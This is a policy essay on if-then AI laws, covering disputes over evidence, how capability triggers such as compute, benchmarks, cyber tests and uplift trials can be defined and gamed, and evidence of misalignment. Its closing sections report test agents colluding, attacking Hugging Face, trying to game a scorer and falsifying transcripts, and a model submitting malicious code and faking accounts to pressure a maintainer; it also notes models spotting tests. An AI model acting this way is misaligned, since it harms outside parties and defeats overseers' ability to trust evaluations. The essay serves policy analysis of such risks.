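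Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that compromise between the camps is "unlikely to work". One of their examples is open-weight models, which anyone can download. Encouraging these models spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable system if AI is not. This is a good argument against compromising today, but a weaker one against a policy that allows open models now and restricts them only if specified evidence appears. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to that themselves. They say governments should cautiously promote competition and open models while preparing to change course if AI's trajectory changes. They don't specify what evidence should prompt the change, and they doubt that evidence will resolve the differences between the two worldviews.

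They also object to basing policy on probabilities such as p. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable records or models for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about p is not much of a problem for the if-then law, which in the example is the best choice over a wide range of p. But q is just as hard to estimate, and for a worried person a small change in q can reverse the conclusion.

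#### Limits on state power

Some objections would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this concern motivated many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. An if-then law partly addresses the concern, because the restriction takes effect only after evidence appears that everyone can examine. But a test can establish only what a model can do, so legislators would still have to decide how much freedom to give up for safety.

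The 2026 essay sets out three features that make a government measure "extraordinary" and so harder to justify. The measure restricts people because of predicted harm, burdens people who would not directly cause that harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. An if-then law follows normal procedures, since a legislature debates and passes it. It also relies somewhat less on prediction than an immediate ban does, because it responds to a demonstrated capability, though a capability is not yet a harm. But it still burdens the developer rather than the criminal who would misuse the model.

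Kapoor and Narayanan also expect such restrictions to grow. They estimated that openly available models were at most a few months behind the best closed ones. If a trigger stopped one company from releasing a model, similar abilities would soon appear in models that anyone could download. The government would then have either to give up or to extend its control to open models, and perhaps eventually to research. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop. An if-then law can set clearer limits than an open-ended emergency power, because its text can list the permitted responses and rule out others. But if those responses proved too weak, the legislature would face pressure to add more.

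These sceptics want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. A law whose trigger released money for that work, or gave defenders access to a model a few months before its general release, might suit them better. Kapoor and Narayanan are relatively relaxed about voluntary testing before release, partly because it could give defenders more time. But someone who fears losing control of a superintelligent system would find such a law far too weak.

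#### The cost of an agency that looks for danger

Monitoring may have drawbacks beyond its expense. An agency set up to look for a danger has a reason to find it, since a finding brings it money and influence, while years of reassuring results might lead a legislature to close it. Its staff are also likely to be people who take the danger seriously. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky, who is not a sceptic, acknowledges that creating a regulatory agency is hard to reverse. Creating one gives particular people powers that opponents may be able to remove only through another political fight.

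The Cato Institute article raises a more partisan worry, that officials might "cry wolf" about safety to block models from companies they dislike. It says private auditors might protect against this, but warns that companies could capture the government's scheme for licensing them. An ambitious agency would find danger too often, whereas an auditor that depends on the companies it audits would find it too rarely.

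Karnofsky suggests starting with an institute that can hire experts and publish reports but cannot compel anyone to act. Legislators could give it more or less power once they saw how credible its work was. This would probably reassure doubters, because they would be accepting only a source of information. But if the legislature has to vote again before the institute's findings have any force, the country does not have an if-then law, even if its monitoring is good.

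### Is a demand for evidence a way to delay?

Some people who want stronger regulation distrust if-then laws because these laws rest on the premise that governments should wait for evidence. Debate over that premise grew heated in 2024. That September, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that "highly committal" policy should rest on strong evidence of the risks it addresses, because significant legislation without such evidence might do more harm than good. Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed SB 1047 the same month, calling for an approach grounded in empirical evidence.

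Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They compared recent statements about AI with earlier ones about tobacco and climate change. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They also noted that five of the 17 researchers, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. The article later carried a general note that some of its authors had unlisted affiliations.

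The conflicts of interest are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. Casper and colleagues' more important point is that the available evidence is biased. Companies hold much of it and can choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report explaining them. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A good record can mislead too, since the space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

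Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it needs the information these rules produce.

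One source lists 15 goals for process rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the United States had fully met only one of them, by having a government institute for AI safety. California and New York have since enacted some of the others.

In an if-then law, the monitoring is a process rule and should start at once, while the response is usually a substantive rule and can wait. If the monitoring also waits for evidence, the law may never take effect, because nobody will have to look for what would trigger it. Companies may prefer not to look. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down the dangers of their products, since an opponent could use the documents in court. If the trigger depends on a company's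 own findings, the company has a similar reason to avoid certain tests unless the law requires them.

Doubters might answer that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that if they do, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. That is a reasonable defence of monitoring, but it also confirms that the price of the tests may not be a doubter's only concern. Doubters who think policymakers are easily frightened also have to consider the regulation that the results might prompt.

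#### A map from evidence to policy

The article that Casper and colleagues criticised contains an answer to the charge of delay. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" that would map possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. People who disagree about how likely large AI-enabled cyberattacks are, for example, could still work out what governments should do if evidence for them appeared. This is essentially the compromise argument, made by a group that wanted a high standard of evidence.

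An article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, welcomed the blueprint and noted that it resembles if-then commitments. It called the approach "worldview-agnostic" and challenged everyone asking for evidence-based policy to name the concrete triggers that would persuade them to act. It said that if they refused, others could fairly suspect them of wanting no regulation at all.

The challenge is fair, and the blueprint did not meet it. The blueprint named no capability that should trigger a particular response, and it described the responses only as candidates, which no government would have to adopt. Casper and colleagues called the group's four milestones, of which the blueprint was the last, "unworkably vague". Nobody could tell whether the group had reached them, so anyone who wanted to delay could always claim that more work remained.

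The disagreement over what counts as evidence has narrowed since then. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of the 2024 article, also helped lead *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which treats prediction, modelling and simulation as legitimate evidence alongside observed harm. On that view, a government can act on a test that suggests an attack is possible, without waiting for one to happen. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how strong the test result must be.

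### Have any sceptics backed an if-then law?

There is little evidence that prominent sceptics support binding triggers. The closest example is Narayanan, one of the 17 researchers behind the blueprint. His signature shows that he was willing to discuss in advance how governments should respond to particular evidence, but not that he would support making the response automatic.

In November 2025, he and Kapoor published a joint essay with three authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops extremely fast and transforms the world within a few years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which appeared in the magazine *Asterisk*, lists 11 points of agreement. Both groups want governments to require developers to be open about their safety measures, and independent auditors to evaluate systems regularly, including during training. They also want stronger protection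 for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They think governments should watch for rapid improvements that a company makes in secret, as might happen if AI systems took over AI research.

All of this would help a government notice that a trigger had been met, but none of the 11 points commits it to a particular restriction afterwards. The sceptics did, however, accept that if AI able to do virtually everything top humans can do arrived within a decade, it would not be a normal technology. They also thought their thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeded. The two groups are working on measures that would show early which future is arriving. A legislature could use such measures in a trigger, and the sceptics would find it harder to dismiss a measure they had helped design.

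Ball has gone further than most sceptics in writing thresholds into a legal text. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagreed over SB 1047. Soon after the veto, they found that they agreed on much about transparency, as they wrote in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses.

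Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, follows that approach. It would require companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years to publish a safety framework. The framework would have to set out capability thresholds, how the company tests for them, what the company will do when a model reaches one, and when the company would stop training or releasing a model. The draft treats the first time a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold as a "critical safety incident", and each framework would have to commit the company to reporting such incidents to outsiders by a deadline.

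The draft therefore contains most of the parts of an if-then policy, but the company chooses both the trigger and the response. The Federal Trade Commission could penalise a company that failed to publish a proper framework. Officials could not order a halt when a model reached a threshold, and the draft doesn't expressly require a company to carry out the halt it has described. According to the draft, negligence lawsuits and similar claims suit fast-changing technology better than static rules or licences do. Ball's views may have changed since. He now works at OpenAI, according to a July 2026 copy of the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of AI companies.

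The Cato Institute article takes a similar position. It supports mandatory disclosure, outside audits and a federal testing centre, partly because they would leave a record for judging a company's conduct after an accident. It favours these measures as an alternative to government approval before release, and does not suggest that a bad test result should automatically lead to restrictions.

SB 1047 is the closest thing to a real test of the compromise argument. According to Transformer, it would have made companies develop and follow their own if-then commitments without dictating what these should be. Sceptics organised against it rather than accepting it as a modest precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor say the opposing camp came together during that fight. The test is imperfect, because the bill would have placed duties on developers from the start, and some opponents had commercial reasons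 to fight it. Sceptics might find a law more acceptable if it required only testing until a model crossed a clearly defined threshold, but they have rarely had to take a position on one.

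## How can a capability trigger be defined and tested?

A law can define a dangerous capability by the computation used to train a model, a benchmark score, a test of a harmful skill, a trial comparing people with and without the model, or an estimate of risk. The measures available earliest are the least informative about danger. A developer knows before training starts how much computation it will use, but that figure predicts poorly what the model will be able to do. Estimating risk would address the harm itself, but nobody can yet do it reliably.

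*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing a threshold that matches the aim of the law, then checking when someone can first measure it, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Without outside verification, a company may decide that the law does not apply to it. The report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that may have had little effect for this reason.

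| Measure | What it captures | When it is available | How a developer could game it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of the training effort | Before training | Shift computation from training to use | Better methods need less computation |
| Benchmark score | Performance on a fixed set of questions | During or after training | Test the model with a weak setup | Models reach the maximum score |
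| Test of a dangerous skill | Ability to do a realistic harmful task | During or after training | Allow too few attempts or too little computation | Models and real defences both improve |
| Trial with people | How much the model helps its users | Often months after training | Recruit weak participants or give them too little time | Newer models appear before the trial ends |
| Estimated risk | The likelihood and severity of harm | After testing | Choose favourable assumptions | Attackers and society's defences change |

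### Compute as a first filter

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using compute thresholds only to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. Developers can prepare early because they budget for compute in advance, and data-centre operators could help check their compute figures. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, which is an imperfect guide to risk.

A fixed compute threshold also covers less as training methods improve. California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years. The law would no longer cover a new model with the same ability.

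Two other trends make a count of training compute less useful. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which does not add to the count. They also train models on the outputs of other models, and it is unclear whether the computation used to produce those outputs should be included. The California report concludes that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone.

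The report also cautions against thresholds based on general measures of company size, such as headcount. Some leading AI developers have few staff, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Counting a model's users makes more sense if the concern is that much of the economy depends on the model, but users can be counted only after it is released. If anyone can download the model, its developer may not know how many people use it.

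In an if-then policy, compute works best for deciding who must run tests. The test results can then trigger the costly response.

### How quickly a benchmark score ages

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in July 2025. The best model at the time scored about 5 percent, and Epoch warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.

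A legislator in July 2025 might have thought a trigger at 50 percent was many years away, but a model reached that score within 14 months. An if-then law is supposed to work whenever the evidence arrives, so the early date would not have made the trigger wrong. The trigger would have been wrong if the drafters had picked 50 percent because it seemed remote, with no reason to think a model became dangerous at that score. The benchmark also stopped being much use for comparing the best models, because Claude Fable 5 had already reached 90.2 percent.

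The test also changed. OpenAI found more errors in the problems than expected, and after an audit Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 and removed seven. If a model had solved 24 of the original problems, and none of those were removed, its score would have risen from 48 percent to 56 percent and passed a 50 percent trigger without any change in the model. A law that refers to a benchmark therefore has to name the version.

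A capability trigger must also specify the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark, with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9 percent with a different adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). If a law had set its threshold at 80 percent, the choice of software would have determined whether the model crossed it.

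OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the higher score, as expected from a company selling a product. A legal trigger would reverse that incentive, because a developer that faced restrictions for a high score would have a reason to use the weaker setup or stop looking for a better one. Rules against inflating scores would not prevent this.

A model that finds shortcuts might also score high enough to cross a threshold without having the ability that worried the drafters. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

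### Tests of dangerous skills

A safety law needs tests more closely tied to danger than mathematics tests are, because being good at mathematics does no harm in itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether models can break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

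The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

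The models had no human help, and the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Testing without safeguards is appropriate for a capability trigger, because an attacker might get around them or steal the model. The lack of a security team and the head start made the task easier than attacking a well-run company. The results show a large and rapid increase in ability, but they do not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into such a company.

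Failure is harder to interpret than success. If a model fails all 12 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. That rate might be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run used an estimated $50 of computing.

Another set of cyber tests had more mixed results. The security company Irregular asked models to attack real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. A trigger based on the institute's hardest network would have fired, but one based on Irregular's hardest category would not have. The model also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so a drafter should not assume that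 challenges labeled "hard" are consistently more difficult than those with a lower label.

To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer has to find tasks it fails. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, called this an "inability argument" in a February 2025 talk (Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*). He wanted companies to give models progressively harder tasks until they started to fail, and outside researchers to check whether those tasks were good substitutes for the real danger. He warned that suitable tasks were becoming harder to make. METR had spent months creating AI research problems that would occupy a human expert for eight hours, and models already did about as well as the experts in their first two hours.

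Painter suggested that future triggers might have to rely on other evidence, such as incident reports or data on how people use a model. This evidence would be harder to dismiss as artificial, but it arrives after the model is released, and an incident report may arrive after the harm has happened.

A model's own behavior can also make a test unreliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. A low score is weak evidence of safety if the model may behave differently in real use.

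### Trials with and without the model

A model that gives excellent advice on weapons may still add little to what a determined person could find in textbooks or through a search engine. A controlled trial measures this added help, often called uplift, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Painter reported that companies writing safety policies often asked whether existing tests measured this added risk.

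Such trials have to be large when success is rare. Suppose 2 percent of novices would succeed at a difficult laboratory task without the model and 10 percent with it. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A smaller trial could easily miss this fivefold increase, and a developer could then report finding no significant effect.

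Trials can also take too long. Karnofsky's weapons rule gives the novice six months to work, and a trial of GPT-6 Astra lasting that long would still have been running when GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. Researchers can shorten the tasks, but shorter tasks may not test the persistence and troubleshooting that a real project requires. Trials are therefore better suited to confirming a warning from a faster test than to providing the first warning.

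The drafter also has to decide which tools the comparison group may use. If the group can use every AI model already on the market, each new model may add only a little danger, even though the total danger has grown a great deal since people had only search engines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* doesn't settle which baseline is right, but warns that counting competitors' expected models could encourage every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a particular date, would prevent that, but it could stop a company from releasing a model that adds nothing to what its rivals already offer.

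### Estimated risk

Other industries often set limits on risk itself. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For a British nuclear plant, a member of the public's annual risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

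A limit of this kind would let a legislature treat cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers consistently, and developers could choose the cheapest way to stay within it. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder for a company to decide after a test that whatever risk it had found was acceptable.

The risk is hard to estimate because there have been few relevant AI accidents, and the evidence is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence on possible attackers. A company that wants permission to proceed can exploit this uncertainty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests dividing a biological attack into five steps, from having the idea to releasing the weapon, and asking different experts about each step.

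Asking a different expert about each step makes it harder for any one of them to aim for a convenient total, but small biases still compound. If each of the five steps has a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3 percent chance. If each expert says 30 percent instead, the total falls to about 0.2 percent.

The scope of the limit also matters. American regulators once limited the risk from each of the three main hazards of a rocket launch to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards together. The total risk allowed stayed about the same, but a law that applied the combined figure to each hazard separately would have more than tripled it.

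*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that, for now, risk limits be used mainly to help choose capability thresholds. A regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out how a model could contribute to harm, and then identify the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. This seems right while risk estimates remain so uncertain. A court or official can check whether a model completed a task far more easily than whether the annual chance of a catastrophe exceeds one in a million.

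### Which capabilities deserve a trigger?

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might justify costly protections. Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might appear fairly soon, that testers could measure, and that had either a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He saw no need for a trigger if a cheap, quick safeguard would remove the danger, because developers could just adopt it.

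| Capability | A demanding test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a novice through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt equally difficult but harmless laboratory work | Realistic trials are slow |
| Raising several countries' weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally need top experts | Safeguards may have to withstand attacks by governments |
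| Raising a mid-level state hacking programme to the level of a leading intelligence service | Professional hackers use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it | The possible damage is hard to estimate |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws | Security researchers measure how much faster they find flaws with the model | Defenders may benefit more than attackers |
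| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | Experts compare an AI campaign with traditional ones in a randomised trial | Restrictions may favour people who ignore them |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Models attempt the work of AI researchers, while developers track the overall pace of progress | Many research tasks take months to judge |

The case is clearest for the weapons capabilities, since a pandemic can cost trillions of dollars. Karnofsky thought the case for the two cyber capabilities was probably weaker. He gave the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, as an example of what might happen more often. Cyber results since then make those capabilities more urgent to consider, but they do not show whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

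Persuasion seems the worst fit for an automatic restriction. Karnofsky noted that if companies forbid political uses, the advantage may go to people willing to break the rules or steal a model. If companies allow them, wealthy campaigns may gain more influence. Crossing a persuasion threshold might reasonably trigger a public review, but no ban is an obvious response.

#### From the ideal experiment to a quick quiz

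In Karnofsky's ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a real weapon. Nobody could run that experiment, so he proposed designing a "limit eval", the hardest test that researchers could run within about a year. For biological weapons, this might be an entire laboratory project with a harmless organism.

The Nth Country Experiment is a precedent for this sort of exercise. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design one without classified information. The laboratory wanted to learn how easily other countries could do it.

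Researchers can then devise cheaper tests of skills that the full project requires. One might check whether a model can diagnose a failed laboratory procedure, and another might use multiple-choice questions. If the model fails, the result is reassuring only if the testers seriously tried to get its best performance. If it passes, the developer has to run a harder test.

Once a model passes the hardest practical test, further testing cannot provide reassurance. The model may still be unable to cause harm outside the laboratory, but Karnofsky argued that developers should then assume a strong possibility that it can and act accordingly. A law could require a harder test after each pass and treat a refusal to run one as a pass, so that a developer could not avoid the trigger by stopping at an easier test.

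### Why the alarm should come before the danger

If a law takes effect only when a model reaches the dangerous level, the developer may have no time to install protections. A buffer below that level provides that time. It also allows for improvements between tests, which was the purpose of Anthropic's original sixfold margin in effective compute. Finally, it allows for users finding better ways to use a model after release. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much difference the surrounding software can make without further training.

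A buffer between the warning threshold and the danger level can look generous and still be too small. On Irregular's easy challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. If legislators had decided that 60 percent was dangerous and set the warning threshold at 40 percent, testing only finished models would have given no warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol was well below the threshold and GPT-6 Astra was already past the danger level.

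Testing during training would help, because developers could see a score rising before the model was finished. Legislators could also set a lower threshold, but then more models that never become dangerous would cross it. These false alarms are easier to accept if the lower threshold requires only modest steps, such as reporting the result and preparing stronger security, and burdensome restrictions start only at a higher one.

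### False alarms and missed triggers

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, 50 of which are dangerous. The test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 45 dangerous models and misses five. But it also flags 95 of the 950 harmless models, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false.

The regulator could add a second, independent test that is just as accurate. The effect depends on whether the law requires both tests to flag a model or only one of them:

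| What triggers the response | Dangerous models caught | Missed triggers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single test | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| Both of two tests | 40.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Either of two tests | 49.5 | 0.5 | 180.5 |

Requiring a positive result on both tests, rather than on a single test, removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but nearly doubles the number of dangerous models missed. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the response imposes the same burden for every model and always prevents the harm. Compared with requiring both tests, relying on a single test means 90 more responses and 4.5 fewer misses, or 20 responses for each miss avoided. Responding to a positive result on either test adds another 90 responses and avoids another 4.5 misses.

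Requiring both tests is therefore the better rule if missing a dangerous model does less than 20 times as much harm as responding to one. Above that ratio, the law should take effect when either test flags the model. In the earlier example of doubters and worried people, the loss was only four times the cost of the measure, which would favour requiring both. The ratio might easily exceed 20 for a model that could help kill thousands of people, so requiring both tests may be the riskier rule for the worst dangers.

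These figures hold only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Two quizzes drawn from the same textbooks would probably flag many of the same harmless models. If the second test flagged half the harmless models that the first had flagged, 47.5 false alarms would remain instead of 9.5. A quiz and a laboratory trial would make a better pair, though a model that deliberately did badly on tests might go undetected by both.

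How much an alarm can be trusted also depends on the proportion of models that are dangerous. If half of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same single test would produce 450 true alarms and only 50 false ones. If dangerous models become more common, an alarm that officials could reasonably doubt today might deserve much more trust in a few years, even if the test stayed the same.

### A vague clause and a precise one

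Company policies have often described capability thresholds loosely. Karnofsky quotes an OpenAI threshold that refers to "meaningfully improved assistance" and a Google one about "significantly enabling a non-expert". A law written in the same way might read:

> A developer must not release a model that could significantly help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, unless adequate safeguards are in place.

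A developer and a regulator could disagree about almost every part of this clause. It does not specify whether "someone" is a novice or a professional, or whether to compare the model with a search engine or with other models. A strict reading might cover any good programming assistant, while a lenient one might cover nothing until after a disaster. But the clause would also apply to attack methods that its drafters did not foresee.

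A precise clause for the same capability might read:

> A model meets the trigger if it takes full control of the designated test network in at least 6 of 12 attempts, without human help and with its cyber safeguards switched off. Each attempt may last up to 48 hours and use up to $500 of computing. The testing body must use the software setup that performed best in preliminary trials.

This leaves much less room for argument about what the test requires, but the Zero Energy results show which disputes could still arise. A developer might demand a new test because a setup error had given its model a head start. If a fault stopped the twelfth run after five successes, the parties would disagree about whether to repeat it. The developer could also object that the network had no security team, so the result did not show that the model could harm a real company.

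Chance would also affect the result. A model with a true success rate of 40 percent would succeed at least six times in about one-third of such tests. More attempts would make the result more reliable but cost more. The clause would also not cover a model that was poor at breaking into networks but very good at tricking employees into giving up their passwords.

A law could combine the two approaches by describing the danger in general terms and presuming that any model that meets the precise test is dangerous. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure. The presumption is based on training compute, but the Commission can also consider other evidence, such as benchmark results or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models the numerical thresholds miss. The drawback is that officials regain some of the discretion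 that a precise trigger was meant to remove.

### Who may update the definition?

Tests will need replacing more often than most legislatures can amend a law, so another body must be able to update them. That body need not also decide how much risk the public should bear. Choosing a laboratory task or a test network is mostly a technical job, while deciding on acceptable risk is a political judgement, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* regards as more legitimate for regulators to make than companies.

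The legislature could sensibly define the danger and the response, and have a technical body maintain the tests. That body would publish each proposed change to the tests with its reasons, and run the old and new tests side by side for a time. Developers could provide evidence, but they should not choose the test that determines whether they can release a model. They also should not see the exact tasks in advance, because they could train a model to fail them.

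Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could change the compute threshold only to narrow the law's coverage. For a capability trigger, the opposite rule seems safer. The technical body could tighten a test when models got around it, but would need the legislature's approval to loosen one. Developers might reasonably want protection too, such as a notice period for non-urgent changes.

The greatest danger in updating a test is that it may become harder each time a model passes it. Researchers have good reasons to make tests harder. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems from which Epoch could still learn after models mastered FrontierMath Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra solved only two. The AI Security Institute likewise built Zero Energy after a model completed its easier network.

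In a law, the same practice could prevent the trigger from ever firing. When a model passes the test, officials may conclude that the test was too easy. Sometimes they will be right, but they should have to show that the test failed to measure the danger, and a high score alone is not evidence that it failed. The law could let the technical body write a harder test for future models while keeping the response in force for any model that had already passed the old one.

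## What evidence of misalignment could serve as a trigger?

Misalignment is harder to establish than capability. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but misalignment is a tendency, which testers must infer from what a model does, how often and in which circumstances. A model that deletes a user's files without permission may have misunderstood the request or treated the files as an obstacle, and the record of its actions could look the same either way. A model may also behave better when it suspects that it is being tested.

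A good test result may therefore guarantee little. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and better than other developers' models, though it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Weeks later, during a British government test, Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer who was not involved in the test.

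### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through one of OpenAI's internal systems. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into its servers on 11 July, and two days later Hugging Face locked out those still running.

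OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files.

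The agents mainly wanted to pass their exercises. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the exercises could not be solved in the intended way, and agents given these looked for ways to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, and they hoped to find data at Hugging Face that would reveal how it worked. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out. In their reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. At least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained some falsified records, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments.

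This was misalignment in the sense that the agents used means nobody intended, since each had been instructed to use only one specified flaw. It is much less clear why they behaved this way. One researcher suggested that they took orders from each other because their training had rewarded collaboration in some settings. Wijk and colleagues could not check this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

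In the weeks before the attack, agents had already misused the same internal system. They were leaving each other messages there when they gained administrator access on 26 June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the security flaw, moved to a fresh copy of the system and let experiments resume on 7 July. The next day, agents set up a new message board. OpenAI had closed one route, but the agents still tended to look for others. A law that lifted its restrictions as soon as a developer fixed the security flaw would have allowed the same restart.

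### The British incident and the study that followed

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem later that month. Its incident report, quoted in Willison (2026), counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. The agents' attempts against real people and organisations failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

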